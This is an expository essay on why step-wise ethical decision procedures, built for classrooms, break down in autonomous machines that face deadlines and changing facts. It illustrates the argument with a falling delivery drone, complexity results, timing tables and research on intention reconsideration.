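# Step-wise ethical decision procedures in autonomous systems: their limits when time is short and facts change

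## What is a step-wise ethical decision procedure, and what does it assume?

A step-wise ethical decision procedure is a method for working through a moral problem in a sequence of stages, with an answer only at the end. Teachers of business, professional and computer ethics have used such procedures for decades, and the procedures differ little in structure. In Bucknell University's *Seven-Step Approach to Ethical Analysis*, for example, the user establishes the relevant facts, names the moral issues, works out whom the decision will affect, lists the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, notes the practical constraints on each, and then asks which actions are morally justified, all things considered.

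These methods were designed for people, but they matter for machines because some machines now act without a person approving each move, and some researchers want such machines to reason about right and wrong as well as behave safely. A drone working through a list of steps faces problems that a student in a seminar rarely does: time is short, the surroundings change, and a fact on which the whole analysis depends may turn out to be false.

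### Procedures for classrooms and offices

Many of the procedures began as teaching tools. The Online Ethics Center's *Seven Step Method for Ethical Decision-Making*, a guide for case discussions, courses and workshops, presents a method devised by the philosopher Michael Davis of the Illinois Institute of Technology. According to *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), which evaluates the nine-step RESOLVEDD strategy in software development, Pfeiffer and Forsberg intended this business ethics strategy for teaching practical ethics to undergraduates.

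*Ethical Decision-Making Model for Student Affairs* (Kocet, McCauley and Thompson, 2009) sets out twelve steps for university staff. The user develops an ethical worldview, identifies the dilemma, weighs the competing principles, selects professional standards, examines the cultural context, and looks up laws and campus policies. The user then searches for precedents, consults colleagues, evaluates the consequences of acting and of not acting, makes a choice, carries it out, and reflects on it.

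In 2002 the computer ethicist Walter Maner surveyed the procedures that applied ethicists commonly recommend and mapped them onto one set of twelve stages (different from the twelve steps above). He identified faults that many of the procedures share and showed how the combined model could be used both generally and in computer ethics. Maner called the procedures heuristics. In his view, no general algorithm can guarantee that ethical deliberation reaches a valid result, but a good guide can make deliberation much more dependable.

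Business ethics also has looser models. In 1986 the psychologist James Rest described moral behaviour in terms of four components: a person notices that a situation has a moral side, judges what would be right, forms the intention to do it, and carries the intention out. The model describes what has to go well in a person for moral behaviour to occur, and researchers use it to look for where the process fails. Pauli and Arthur, for instance, ask whether moral disengagement, roughly the habit of excusing oneself from one's own standards, affects how the judgements of information-systems professionals turn into intentions.

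Laura Nash's 1981 article "Ethics Without the Sermon" offers twelve questions for a manager facing a particular decision. The manager asks herself, for example, whether she has defined the problem accurately, how it looks from the other side, whom her decision could injure, whether she can talk to those people before deciding, and whether her position will seem as sound in the long run as it does today. Rest's model sets no timetable, whereas Nash's questions suit a manager who has time to meet with people before she decides.

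### What the procedures take for granted

None of these authors set out to write about time. Their procedures nevertheless work well only if the situation cooperates in several ways.

The user of a step-wise procedure gathers the facts near the beginning and then treats them as fixed while reasoning. A written case study does not change while a class discusses it. The Online Ethics Center accepts that no case study can include every fact, and has participants fill the gaps with assumptions. Under the *Sample Ethical Decision-Making Model*, an appendix to a United States government manual on business ethics, the decision-maker settles at the start what she can reasonably assume to be true "for purposes of this choice only".

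Davis allowed for new facts more carefully than most. *A Web-Assisted Graduate Course in Cyber and Professional Ethics* describes the version of his procedure that Molluzzo gave to students at Pace University in New York. The user makes a tentative choice and then reviews the earlier steps, checking among other things for relevant facts that came to light during the review. The review ends when the user is satisfied. This is a safeguard against new facts, but it has no time limit, since each pass can lead to another.

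Davis later had to deal with changing facts himself. In *Three Nuclear Disasters and a Hurricane* (2012), he recalls that the facts about the Fukushima nuclear accident changed almost daily when he began an ethics paper on it. Because he was writing a paper, he could pick a cut-off date. He stopped worrying about the changes on October 15, 2011, seven months after the accident, and from then on corrected a fact only when a reader or listener pointed out the error.

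The procedures also assume that someone can finish listing the options and the people affected. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a very thorough version for computer-security researchers, called "ethics modeling". The researchers first identify every stakeholder the decision might affect. Then, for each combination of possible decision, stakeholder and asset, they write down the benefits and harms, and the rights that the decision would support or violate. Four options, five stakeholders and three assets make 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations, or 120 entries if each combination has one entry for consequences and another for rights. A team planning next year's study can fill in such a grid. But the grid grows by multiplication, so filling it in takes a computer time too, and nobody can draw it up without first knowing the options.

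Several procedures call for consulting other people, which assumes that someone is within reach and has time to answer. Kocet and colleagues devote their eighth step to consultation and brainstorming. Davis has the user describe the problem to colleagues and listen to what they think of the proposed solution. Nash has managers talk to the people they might injure.

Delay does almost no harm in the settings these procedures were written for. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which the whole discussion is limited to about 75 minutes, to fit a class period, and 10 to 15 of those minutes go to one stage in which participants write reviews from the standpoint of an assigned stakeholder. Molluzzo gave each group two weeks for a case. In his feasibility test, students considered whether the solution had to take effect by a deadline and whether that deadline was negotiable,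 but the test set no limit on the time for thinking.

Textbook writers know that some choices leave no time to work through a list of steps. An online textbook from Nicolet College gives the example of a shopper who receives too much change, has a few seconds to correct the mistake, and relies on values already held. BCcampus' *Overview of the Factors that Affect Ethical-Decision Making*, a chapter for management students, draws on the Cynefin framework, which Snowden and Boone published in 2007 as a guide to managers' decisions in general. Under that framework, a manager analyses a complicated but orderly situation before responding. In a chaotic situation, where patterns appear and vanish, searching for the right answer is pointless and the manager has to respond quickly. Some professions have procedures for emergencies, but the lists described so far are suited to orderly situations.

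For a machine, the most important assumption is that nobody needs an answer before the procedure ends. The choice is the last of seven steps in Bucknell's list and the tenth of twelve in Kocet and colleagues' list. Sara Baase's method, which Molluzzo also handed out, puts three steps of brainstorming and five of analysis before the choice. A person who stops halfway usually still has some basis for a decision, because she started with a leaning and has been testing it along the way. Warner and DeCosse, in *An Environmental Ethics Decision-Making Guide*, tell readers that organising their thinking will help even if they cannot answer every question. A program has no leaning unless somebody builds one in, so if it stops after three stages, it has the output of those stages but no decision.

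### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the procedures have a good answer to much of this: nobody meant the lists to be used without human deliberation. The Romanian philosopher Valentin Muresan makes this case most fully in *A Pluralist Ethical Decision-making Procedure* (2012). He argues that ethical tests are not algorithms, because an algorithm would give one verdict per case, whereas two people can apply the same utilitarian test to the same policy and disagree. Consequences are only probable, someone has to decide which effects are relevant, and there are several utilitarian procedures to choose from. Any verdict is therefore probable and open to revision, and the test helps people understand the problem they still have to deliberate about. Muresan adds that students in the classroom only simulate a moral decision.

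His own remedy is even slower. Moral experts apply several tests to a proposed policy, then use a structured process called an "ethical Delphi" to make their verdicts converge. A political decision follows, based on economic, religious and other grounds. This is a sensible way to make policy on a new biotechnology, but it is too slow for a flight controller.

Molluzzo was just as modest with his students, telling them that the tests were guidelines and were not meant to give clear answers. There is also some evidence that competent people do not typically follow the steps in order. According to *Heuristic Patterns of Ethical Decision Making*, a study of ethical decisions in research settings, they interweave intuition, feeling and more rational phases in something close to trial and error. Barger (2012), in *The Ethical Decision-Making Process*, sets out eight steps for computer ethics and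 asks whether they improve people's decisions or only help them document what they already felt. He thinks they probably improve decisions, but concedes that nobody can prove it.

The reply works as a defence of the lists, but it relies on a human user who knows when to skip a stage, go back or stop early. An engineer who turns a list into a program without changing it removes that user.

### When the decision-maker is a machine

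An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Many such systems involve ethics only in that their designers tried to make them safe; a car can brake for pedestrians without representing harm or duty. An explicit ethical reasoner represents ethical principles and reasons with them. Alaieri and Vellino distinguish the two less sharply in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*. They count a car that detects and avoids pedestrians as behaving ethically from a utilitarian point of view, but they also require that an ethical robot's actions result from a process that morally obliges it to perform them.

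The principles come mainly from three families of moral theory. Consequentialism judges an act by its results, deontology by duties and rights that hold whatever the results, and virtue ethics by character and what a good person would do. In the fourth step of Grand Valley State University's *An Outline for Ethical Decision-Making*, users work out which of these they are relying on. Jones (2016), in *Doing the Right Thing*, a review of ethics teaching for computing students, finds limits in each theory and argues that no single one is adequate for the dilemmas that computing raises. If designers accept this argument, their machine has more tests to run.

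Alaieri and Vellino offer a five-stage model of a robot's decision that closely resembles the lists of steps taught in classrooms. The robot obtains information from its sensors, analyses it, generates alternative courses of action, selects one using an ethical theory, and acts. They based the stages on "sense-plan-act", a standard pattern in robotics. They argue that people will trust a robot only if its ethical decisions are predictable and it can explain them afterwards. They expect a system of explicit rules to give clear explanations, and a neural network that has learned from examples to give much less clear ones. This is a respectable reason to build a step-wise reasoner, but the argument is conceptual and does not establish how long the stages would take.

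Wernaart (2020), in *Developing a roadmap for the moral programming of smart technology*, doubts that the business models can easily be applied to automated, programmed decisions, which he sees as a different kind of process. The models describe how an individual person decides, and researchers have used them to study how character, experience, the employer's reward system and office culture influence that person. Wernaart prefers to start by asking who has the authority to settle the moral question the program will face. He would leave minor matters to the engineer, those that mainly affect the user to the user, and those that affect society to the lawmaker. For the reasoning itself, he considers forms of consequentialism and deontology the most reasonable options, because technology cannot do ethics the way humans do.

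Wernaart's example is Sylvia, a fictional chatbot that advises a mother torn between breastfeeding, which is exhausting her, and infant formula. On his analysis, a utilitarian program would recommend formula, while one based on the child's right to the best nutrition would recommend breast milk. The example shows why somebody has to choose the ethical theory beforehand, but the mother can wait for a reply. Wernaart deliberately avoids life-or-death cases such as a self-driving car about to crash, so his objection to the business models holds even when there is plenty of time, and urgency is an additional problem.

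### A drone with eight seconds

In a hypothetical case, a delivery drone loses most of its power 40 metres above a town and begins to sink at a steady 5 metres per second. It can still steer to a half-empty car park, a school playing field or a flat roof. It will reach the ground in 8 seconds, which is its decision window, the time between the moment a choice arises and the moment events settle it. The drone is an explicit ethical reasoner, and its designers have given it the classroom procedure in five stages of 2 seconds each.

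| Stage | Time at end of stage | Height left | What the drone has by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the facts | 2 s | 30 m | Its position, the wind, the people in view |
| List those affected | 4 s | 20 m | People on the ground, neighbours, the owner of the parcel |
| List the options | 6 s | 10 m | Car park, playing field, roof |
| Test the options against principles | 8 s | 0 m | An assessment of each site |
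| Decide | 10 s | Already on the ground | A landing site, 2 seconds too late |

The drone hits the ground before it finishes the procedure. By then it has done four fifths of the work and stored an assessment of every site, but it comes down wherever it was drifting, just as it would have with no ethical reasoning on board.

Faster hardware helps less than one might expect. If each stage took 1.6 seconds, the drone would reach a decision at the instant of landing, which is still too late because it has to fly to the site it has chosen. If that flight takes 3 seconds, the decision must be ready by second 5, so each stage gets 1 second, half of what it takes now. Even then, the drone would choose a site using information about the ground that it finished gathering four seconds earlier.

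None of this counts against the moral theory that the drone applies. Philosophers distinguish a standard of rightness, which determines what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing what to do. If the right landing site is the one with the least expected harm, and that is the car park, then the car park is right whether or not any calculation identifies it in time. A consequentialist can also judge the procedure by its results, and may well prefer a cruder method that finds the car park nine times in ten within 4 seconds to an exact one that finishes after the crash. A deontologist can reach much the same view, because a duty to take care of the people below is hard to fulfil if the decision comes too late.

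## How long does ethical analysis take a machine?

In the drone example, each stage took a fixed 2 seconds. In programs researchers have built, the time depends on how much the program has to consider, and it can grow very quickly.

In the blog post *The Chidi Anagonye Problem in Machine Ethics* (2019), machine ethics researcher Daniel Kasenberg describes his algorithm for working out how an agent can violate a set of moral norms as little as possible, even when they conflict. The norms are written in a logical language, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, so each new one multiplies the time. The algorithm is quick with three or four norms in a toy environment, but it can take hours with seven or eight.

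Some invented timings show how steeply the time grows. If four norms took one second and eight took an hour, each extra norm would multiply the time by about 7.7. At that rate, even a short rulebook of twelve norms would take 3,600 hours, or 150 days.

Kasenberg named the problem after a character in the television comedy *The Good Place*, an ethicist who analyzes every choice so thoroughly that he seldom acts in time to do any good. He thinks much of machine ethics has the same weakness. Researchers often have a program examine all the consequences of every possible course of action, and they keep this manageable by demonstrating it on very simple situations. He thinks such programs could be useful for advising people who have no deadline, but not for controlling a robot. In one of his examples, a driver turns a corner, finds someone crossing the road, and can swerve at almost no risk. Few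 people would call this a dilemma, but a program that had to examine every option first could hit the pedestrian before deciding to swerve.

This is one researcher's informal report on one algorithm, but others have had the same problem. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed the main implemented explicit ethical reasoners and observed that most had made some compromise on working in real time. They give no timings and had only a handful of systems to survey.

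The descriptions of the systems suggest compromises of this kind. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built an "ethical consequence engine" that simulates what would happen to nearby people and robots after each action open to the machine. The first version divided the space into a grid and simulated every possible action. The later version, on humanoid robots, simulated only a limited sample for practical reasons, so the robot could not choose an option outside it. ETHAN, a system tested on scenarios with unmanned aircraft, only had to rank plans it received from a separate planner, each already annotated with the principles it would violate.

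Dennis and Fisher also point out that some ethical reasoners don't have to decide quickly. One system in their survey monitors conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver, and steps in if, for example, someone raises their voice. It has more time to reach a decision than a robot trying to prevent an accident, and a program advising a committee would have minutes.

### Why the work multiplies

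Suppose the falling drone can sound a siren, release its parcel, open a parachute and cut its motors. It has to evaluate combinations of these actions, because the value of one can depend on the others. Cutting the motors, for example, is sensible with the parachute open and disastrous without it. If the actions' values were independent, the drone could score them one by one and carry out the good ones, so ten actions would need only ten evaluations.

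If a drone has *n* possible actions, it can combine them in 2ⁿ − 1 ways, since each action is either included or left out and the case in which the drone does nothing is not counted. Three actions give seven combinations: three single actions, three pairs and one set of all three. The number grows faster if the order of the actions matters, as it does with a parachute and motors. The table assumes that each action is used at most once and that the computer evaluates a million possibilities per second.

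| Possible actions | Combinations | Time needed | Ordered sequences | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 microseconds | 64 | 64 microseconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 millisecond | 9,864,100 | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 second | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 210,000 years |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 18 minutes | 7.2 × 10³² | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ years |

This computer can evaluate every combination of 22 actions in 4.2 seconds, which fits within a decision window of 8 seconds. With 23 actions it needs 8.4 seconds, which is too long. A computer a thousand times faster could handle at most 32 actions in the same window, ten more than this one.

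Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in its size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Scoring *n* actions one by one is tractable, but going through all their combinations is not, because there are 2ⁿ of them and 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every polynomial.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes", even if finding that proof is slow. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that is polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete, and most researchers expect them to be harder than anything in NP.

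### Other sources of difficulty

The table treats the outcome of each combination as known. A machine usually has to estimate these outcomes, and one common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general. Three years later Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the same for approximations with guaranteed accuracy.

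The time an analysis takes depends largely on the shape of the network. The variables form a simple chain if the wind affects the drone's drift, the drift affects the landing point, and the landing point affects the chance of injury. For a chain, the work grows as the number of variables times the square of the number of values each can take, so ten variables with four values each need about 160 operations. The work grows faster when many variables depend on many others.

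Decisions get harder when the machine sees only part of the situation and has to act several times, learning a little more after each step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finding the best policy for such problems is PSPACE-complete, even when the number of steps is limited. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

Other people add to the work because they react to the machine. To predict a cyclist, a car may need to consider what the cyclist expects the car to do, and what the cyclist thinks the car expects. In a method that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi published in 2005, the number of sub-problems grows as the number of models considered at each level, raised to the power of the number of levels. Four models and four levels give 4⁴ = 256 sub-problems, each of the partly observed kind just described. Two levels give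 only 16, and the shallower analysis may be nearly as good. De Weerd and colleagues found that artificial agents in some simulated games gained no notable advantage from going beyond the second level.

General moral rules can take little computation to apply. Under a simple form of the golden rule, "do only what you would accept from others", a machine with 10 possible actions and 5 preferences of its own makes 50 comparisons. If it uses the preferences of 20 other people instead, with 5 each, it makes 1,000. That is still trivial for a computer, but finding out what those people want is hard.

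The time a machine needs to reason with rules written in formal logic varies more, depending on the logic. In 2013 Governatori and colleagues showed that one logic of obligations and permissions, in which rules can have exceptions, is tractable, but that logic restricts what the rules can express. Many formal treatments of obligation build on standard logics of necessity and possibility. In several of these logics, deciding whether a statement holds in every possible situation is PSPACE-complete.

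Learning moves much of the cost to an earlier date. A machine that has already learned the right response can simply produce it. In the theory of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a standard formula gives the number of examples that is enough:

*m* = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε the error rate the designer will tolerate, and δ the accepted chance that learning fails. With about a million candidates (2²⁰), an error rate of 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of failure, only roughly 370 examples are needed if one of the candidates is correct. The machine still has to find a candidate that fits the examples, and Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that this search is intractable for some kinds of rule, under standard assumptions.

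These theorems come from statistics, planning, game theory, logic and learning theory. Each applies to an ethical reasoner only if its designers pose the reasoner's task in the form the theorem assumes.

### Are duties quicker to check than consequences?

Many people in machine ethics expect deontology to take less computation than consequentialism, since following a rule looks easier than predicting the future. The two best-known analyses seem to disagree on this. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) defined a condition that each theory requires an action to satisfy and analysed how long it takes to meet. He placed consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes, with hedonism easier than either. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Reynolds found that consequentialism and deontology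 both need exponential time in the worst case.

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) instead found a large gap. They start with a finished plan, an ordered list of actions, and ask how hard it is to check whether the plan is permissible. A person has already given every action and fact a moral value (positive for good, negative for bad, zero for neutral). They then turn six ethical principles into exact tests.

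| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | No action in it is bad in itself | Linear in the length of the plan |
| Do no harm | Skipping some of its actions would not remove any harm present at the end | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm present at the end is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It passes the first and third tests, aims at something good and nothing bad, and has a positive total value at the end | co-NP-complete |
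| Asimovian | No other plan would have avoided any harm present at the end | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | No reachable outcome has a higher total value | PSPACE-complete |

To apply the deontological test, a computer checks each action in the plan for a negative number, so a plan of 20 actions takes 20 checks. To apply the do-no-harm test, it may have to try leaving out every possible set of actions, because a harm can have several causes and may vanish only if the machine skips two or three actions together. Twenty actions give 2²⁰ possible sets, a little over a million. The do-no-harm test is therefore much harder to run in the worst case, and it is classed as "co-NP-complete". Finding one set whose omission removes the harm is enough to show that the plan fails, but no known method can always establish quickly that no such set exists.

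The utilitarian test is harder because the computer has to compare the plan with everything else the machine could have done. Lindner and colleagues prove this by taking any planning puzzle, giving everything in it a value of zero, and adding two prizes worth 1 each. The machine can collect the first prize at any time, but it can collect the second only after solving the puzzle. The plan "collect the first prize" has an outcome worth 1, so a utilitarian may permit it only if the machine cannot collect both prizes, that is, only if the puzzle has no solution. Any program that can judge this plan can therefore tell whether the puzzle is solvable, and that question is PSPACE-complete in general.

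The findings of Reynolds and of Lindner's group concern different computational problems, so they need not conflict, although Stenseke and Balkenius say they do. Lindner's deontological check is fast because someone has already decided which actions are wrong and a planner has already produced the plan. Without the plan, the machine could rule out the forbidden actions, but it would still have to solve an ordinary planning problem with the remaining ones, which is also PSPACE-complete.

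Consequentialist analysis can be quick. A drone with three possible landing sites and a reliable estimate of the harm at each can find the least harmful one with two comparisons. Analysis is slow when it has to search a large space of possibilities, and a designer can formulate a problem under either theory so that it needs a large search or hardly any.

### What stored rules save

Stenseke and Balkenius also studied this trade-off in a small simulation of ten situations, each with several possible actions. They gave every action a random value between −40 and +40, which the program learned by trying the action. They compared three algorithms over 300 decisions and measured the computation each one used by counting its steps.

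The first algorithm, ConsExplore, tries every untested action in a situation, compares all the recorded values, and performs the best action. It repeats the comparison every time the situation comes up. The second, ConsExploit, stops searching once it has an action with a good enough recorded value, and performs that action. The third, ConsExploreDeo, explores as thoroughly as ConsExplore, but then stores the result as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" and applies the rule whenever X comes up again.

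ConsExploit, ConsExplore and ConsExploreDeo all stabilized after about 100 decisions. ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but reached only satisfactory results. ConsExploreDeo reached the same optimal results as ConsExplore with one twentieth of the computation.

The saving depends on repetition. With ten situations over 300 decisions, each comes up about 30 times on average, always with the same actions and the same values. The first time a situation comes up, ConsExploreDeo has no rule for it and must search like ConsExplore. It also has to try the worst actions to find the best one, which is harmless in a simulation but could hurt people if done in flight over a town. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend such exploration only where no action has devastating consequences. Their result supports working out rules before an emergency, if the emergency resembles the situations the rules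 came from.

### How far the hardness results reach

A hardness result describes how computation time grows in the worst cases, which a particular robot may never meet. If an ethical reasoner deals with short plans and few options, even exhaustive search can finish in milliseconds. Four possible actions, for example, give only 15 combinations. Planning programs also often solve large problems from classes that are intractable in general. But a method that is usually fast may not be good enough for a machine that has to act in emergencies, because the next emergency could be one of the slow cases. An engineer who wants a guarantee needs an upper limit on the time, which an average does not provide.

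Ethical reasoning may also be a small part of the machine's total work. Stenseke and Balkenius suggest that a self-driving car with specialised sensors and training on large amounts of data might need almost no time to decide whom to protect in a collision. The sensing or the training could then require far more resources than the ethical reasoning. In the case studies that Dennis and Fisher surveyed, the systems either interpreted their surroundings by very simple means or were given the relevant facts, so the demonstrations left out much of the work that a robot would have to do on a street. This weakens the claim that ethical reasoning is the bottleneck, but the machine must still fit all its work into the time available. If the drone needs 3 of its 8 seconds to recognise people on the ground, it has only 5 left to choose a site and fly there.

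The NP-hardness results rule out a fast general method only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody had proved it by December 2026. For the PSPACE-complete problems, the weaker assumption that PSPACE contains problems outside P is enough. If P did equal NP, the polynomial-time methods might still be too slow to use in practice, since a running time of *n*¹⁰⁰ counts as polynomial.

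If the values of the combinations follow no pattern and the computer can only look them up one at a time, it must check all 2ⁿ − 1 of them, because any one it skips might be the best. This result doesn't depend on any conjecture. Real situations do have patterns, and a good algorithm exploits them. Researchers would have to measure how much time that saves in ethical problems, and the field has no standard tests for doing so.

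### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, argues, more radically, that an explicit ethical reasoner that has inferred its principles from examples of human conduct is not a moral agent. A moral agent, he says, must be able to reach a decision in every situation, and nobody can guarantee that such a machine will. He bases this on the halting problem, for which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

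Passamonti gives the example of a military drone on its way to destroy aircraft at an enemy base. The drone is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. It has already decided to strike when a group of civilians gathers near the target. It must now decide again, and it stays on course until it does. Passamonti imagines a second machine whose only task is to predict whether the drone will reach a new decision, and argues from Turing's theorem that no such machine can always be right. The drone might therefore kill the civilians without ever having decided to, because its calculation never ended.

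The danger is real, but the theorem does not establish the conclusion. Turing showed that no single method can determine for every program whether it will stop, but engineers can still write programs that provably stop. A search through all combinations of 22 actions ends after 4,194,303 evaluations. A neural network that performs a fixed series of calculations also stops on schedule, even if nobody can explain its answer. Passamonti relies on the fact that people cannot inspect what such a machine has learned. Although this makes the machine's decisions hard to predict, it does not make the machine run for ever.

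For programs without such a proof, an independent timer is enough. It can interrupt the drone's reasoning after, say, 4 seconds, whatever state it is in. The drone in the story strikes by default because its designers let the old order stand until a new decision replaces it. With a timer and a default of aborting, the drone would abort the mission if its calculation never finished.

Passamonti also says that a human operator in the same position would always decide, even if the decision is just to carry on. He offers no evidence for this, and people under pressure sometimes freeze.

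A time limit does not guarantee a good answer. Suppose the delivery drone examines its three landing sites in random order and the timer stops it after two. Even if it picks the better of the two, it will miss the best site one time in three. Some algorithms keep a usable answer ready in case they are interrupted, but that answer can still be wrong. For a machine with a deadline, a calculation that finishes an hour late is hardly better than one that never finishes.

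## What goes wrong when the situation changes during the analysis?

An analysis that finishes before the deadline can still lead a machine to do the wrong thing. Suppose the falling drone photographs the car park in its first two seconds and finds it half empty. It spends three more seconds comparing the car park with the playing field and the roof, and chooses the car park. By then a coach has pulled in and forty passengers are getting out. The drone is acting on a stale state, which is information that was true when reasoning began but no longer is when the machine acts.

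Nobody could find this fault by checking the drone's reasoning. An engineer who replayed the flight log with the recorded facts would get the car park every time, which would be the right answer for those facts. A step-wise procedure is especially prone to this problem because it gathers the facts at the start and uses them at the end. The facts also keep getting older after the decision. If the drone stops looking at the ground after 1 second, decides at second 5 and then flies for 3 seconds, it lands relying on facts that are 7 seconds old.

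### Perfect and calculative rationality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), distinguish two kinds of rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected value at every instant, given the information it has received so far. A calculatively rational agent eventually produces the choice that would have been rational when it began to deliberate.

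A perfectly rational drone could still land among the passengers if its camera had no view of the coach, because perfect rationality doesn't require omniscience. But it would have to take in each new fact and recompute its choice instantly. Since computation takes time, Russell and Subramanian conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments. Calculative rationality is achievable but may be of little use, as in their example of a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long.

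Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (2001), call an environment static if it cannot change while an agent deliberates. A chess position, for example, stays the same while a player thinks. If the environment is static and there is no time limit, a calculatively rational agent's answer is still good when it arrives, but in a dynamic environment it may not be. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) and *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) study language-model agents whose surroundings change while they reason.

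Schut and Wooldridge also describe MYCIN, an early expert system that advised doctors on infectious diseases. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to establish whether a specimen was infected, MYCIN could not reach a decision any sooner, and a patient can get much worse in that time. Physicians often have to act before then, on early signs of bacterial growth.

A program that directly implements a classroom procedure achieves calculative rationality at best. This matters more the longer the program takes to run and the faster the relevant facts change.

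### How fast the facts go out of date

Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per second, and that the analysis takes *T* seconds. The probability that the facts survive until the analysis ends is

exp(−*rT*)

where exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If a change arrives every ten seconds on average (*r* = 0.1) and the analysis takes 10 seconds, the probability is exp(−1), or 37 per cent. At *r* = 0.3 it is exp(−3), or 5 per cent.

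A careful designer might have the drone start again whenever something changes, so that it never acts on old facts. Each attempt succeeds with probability exp(−*rT*), so the drone needs exp(*rT*) attempts on average. Adding up the time it spends on all of them gives a mean time to finish of

(exp(*rT*) − 1) / *r*

With *T* = 10 and *r* = 0.1, the drone abandons 1.7 attempts on average, each after about 4.2 seconds, and then completes one in 10 seconds, for a total of about 17 seconds. At *r* = 0.3, it abandons 19 attempts on average, each after about 2.8 seconds, and takes about 64 seconds in total.

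The table applies this to a drone that is higher up and has 30 seconds to choose a landing site. The last column gives the probability that the drone completes an analysis in that time if it restarts the analysis at every change.

| Length of analysis | Changes per second | Facts survive one analysis | Mean time with restarts | Finished within 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.1 | 61% | 6.5 s | over 99.9% |
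| 10 s | 0.1 | 37% | 17 s | 90% |
| 20 s | 0.1 | 14% | 64 s | 27% |
| 5 s | 0.3 | 22% | 12 s | 96% |
| 10 s | 0.3 | 5% | 64 s | 33% |
| 20 s | 0.3 | 0.2% | 22 minutes | 1% |

If the analysis takes 10 seconds and relevant facts change 0.3 times per second, a drone that ignores changes always has an answer after 10 seconds, but 95% of the time something relevant has changed since the analysis began. A drone that restarts whenever something changes has an up-to-date answer a third of the time and no answer the rest of the time.

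Shortening the analysis reduces the total time by much more than the seconds cut from the analysis itself. At 0.3 changes per second, cutting the analysis from 10 seconds to 5 reduces the mean time with restarts from 64 seconds to 12, because *T* is in the exponent. This is a reason to use a cruder ethical test if it is faster, even when the thorough one would fit comfortably within the deadline.

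The model is too pessimistic in some ways, because a change in the facts need not change the answer. One more pedestrian beside the car park probably makes no difference, while the coach does. If only one change in five would alter the choice, a 10-second analysis at *r* = 0.3 still gives the right site 55 per cent of the time, since exp(−0.06 × 10) = 0.55. However, the drone may have to repeat much of the analysis to find out whether a change matters. A good program would also reuse the parts of its analysis that a change does not affect, and would forecast some changes, such as the path of a coach already turning in at the gate. On the other hand, real changes come in clusters, as when a school playing field stays empty all morning and then fills in a minute.

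### Bold agents and cautious agents

An agent can ignore all changes, restart its analysis at every one, or do something in between. AI researchers have studied this choice for decades as "intention reconsideration", the problem of when an agent that has settled on a plan should stop to check whether the plan is still good.

An agent that never reconsiders its plan can waste all its effort. In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues describe Milou, a simulated robot that collects potato crisps from two rooms of a food factory for testing. Milou sets off for room A and finds the door closed. If it couldn't detect that its plan had failed, it would circle outside the door forever. Its navigation software therefore keeps scoring the adequacy of the current plan from 0 to 1. The score drops to 0 at the closed door and recovers only to 0.2 for a detour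 through a cluttered corridor. This is low enough to make Milou reconsider, and it fetches the crisps from room B first. The researchers offered this single simulated run as an illustration.

Reconsidering too often also wastes time that the agent could have spent acting. To find the right balance by experiment, researchers needed a world whose rate of change they could control. Pollack and Ringuette built one in 1990 and described it in *Introducing the Tileworld*. Tileworld consists of a simulated robot in an environment that changes unpredictably, and the experimenter can adjust both. In the simplified version that later studies used, the robot moves around a grid and scores by reaching holes, which appear and disappear as it travels.

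*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares two kinds of agent in the Tileworld simulation. Bold agents carry out a whole plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, but cautious agents overtook them when it changed fast.

Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* repeated the comparison with a third agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. It draws on Russell and Wefald's idea that thinking is itself an action, which an agent should take only when the expected improvement to its plan outweighs the time it takes. In Tileworld, the agent divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. If its current target is closer than the result,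 it keeps going, and otherwise it reconsiders. With an average distance of 10 squares and two new holes expected, the result is 5, so the agent would continue towards a hole 3 squares away but reconsider one 7 squares away.

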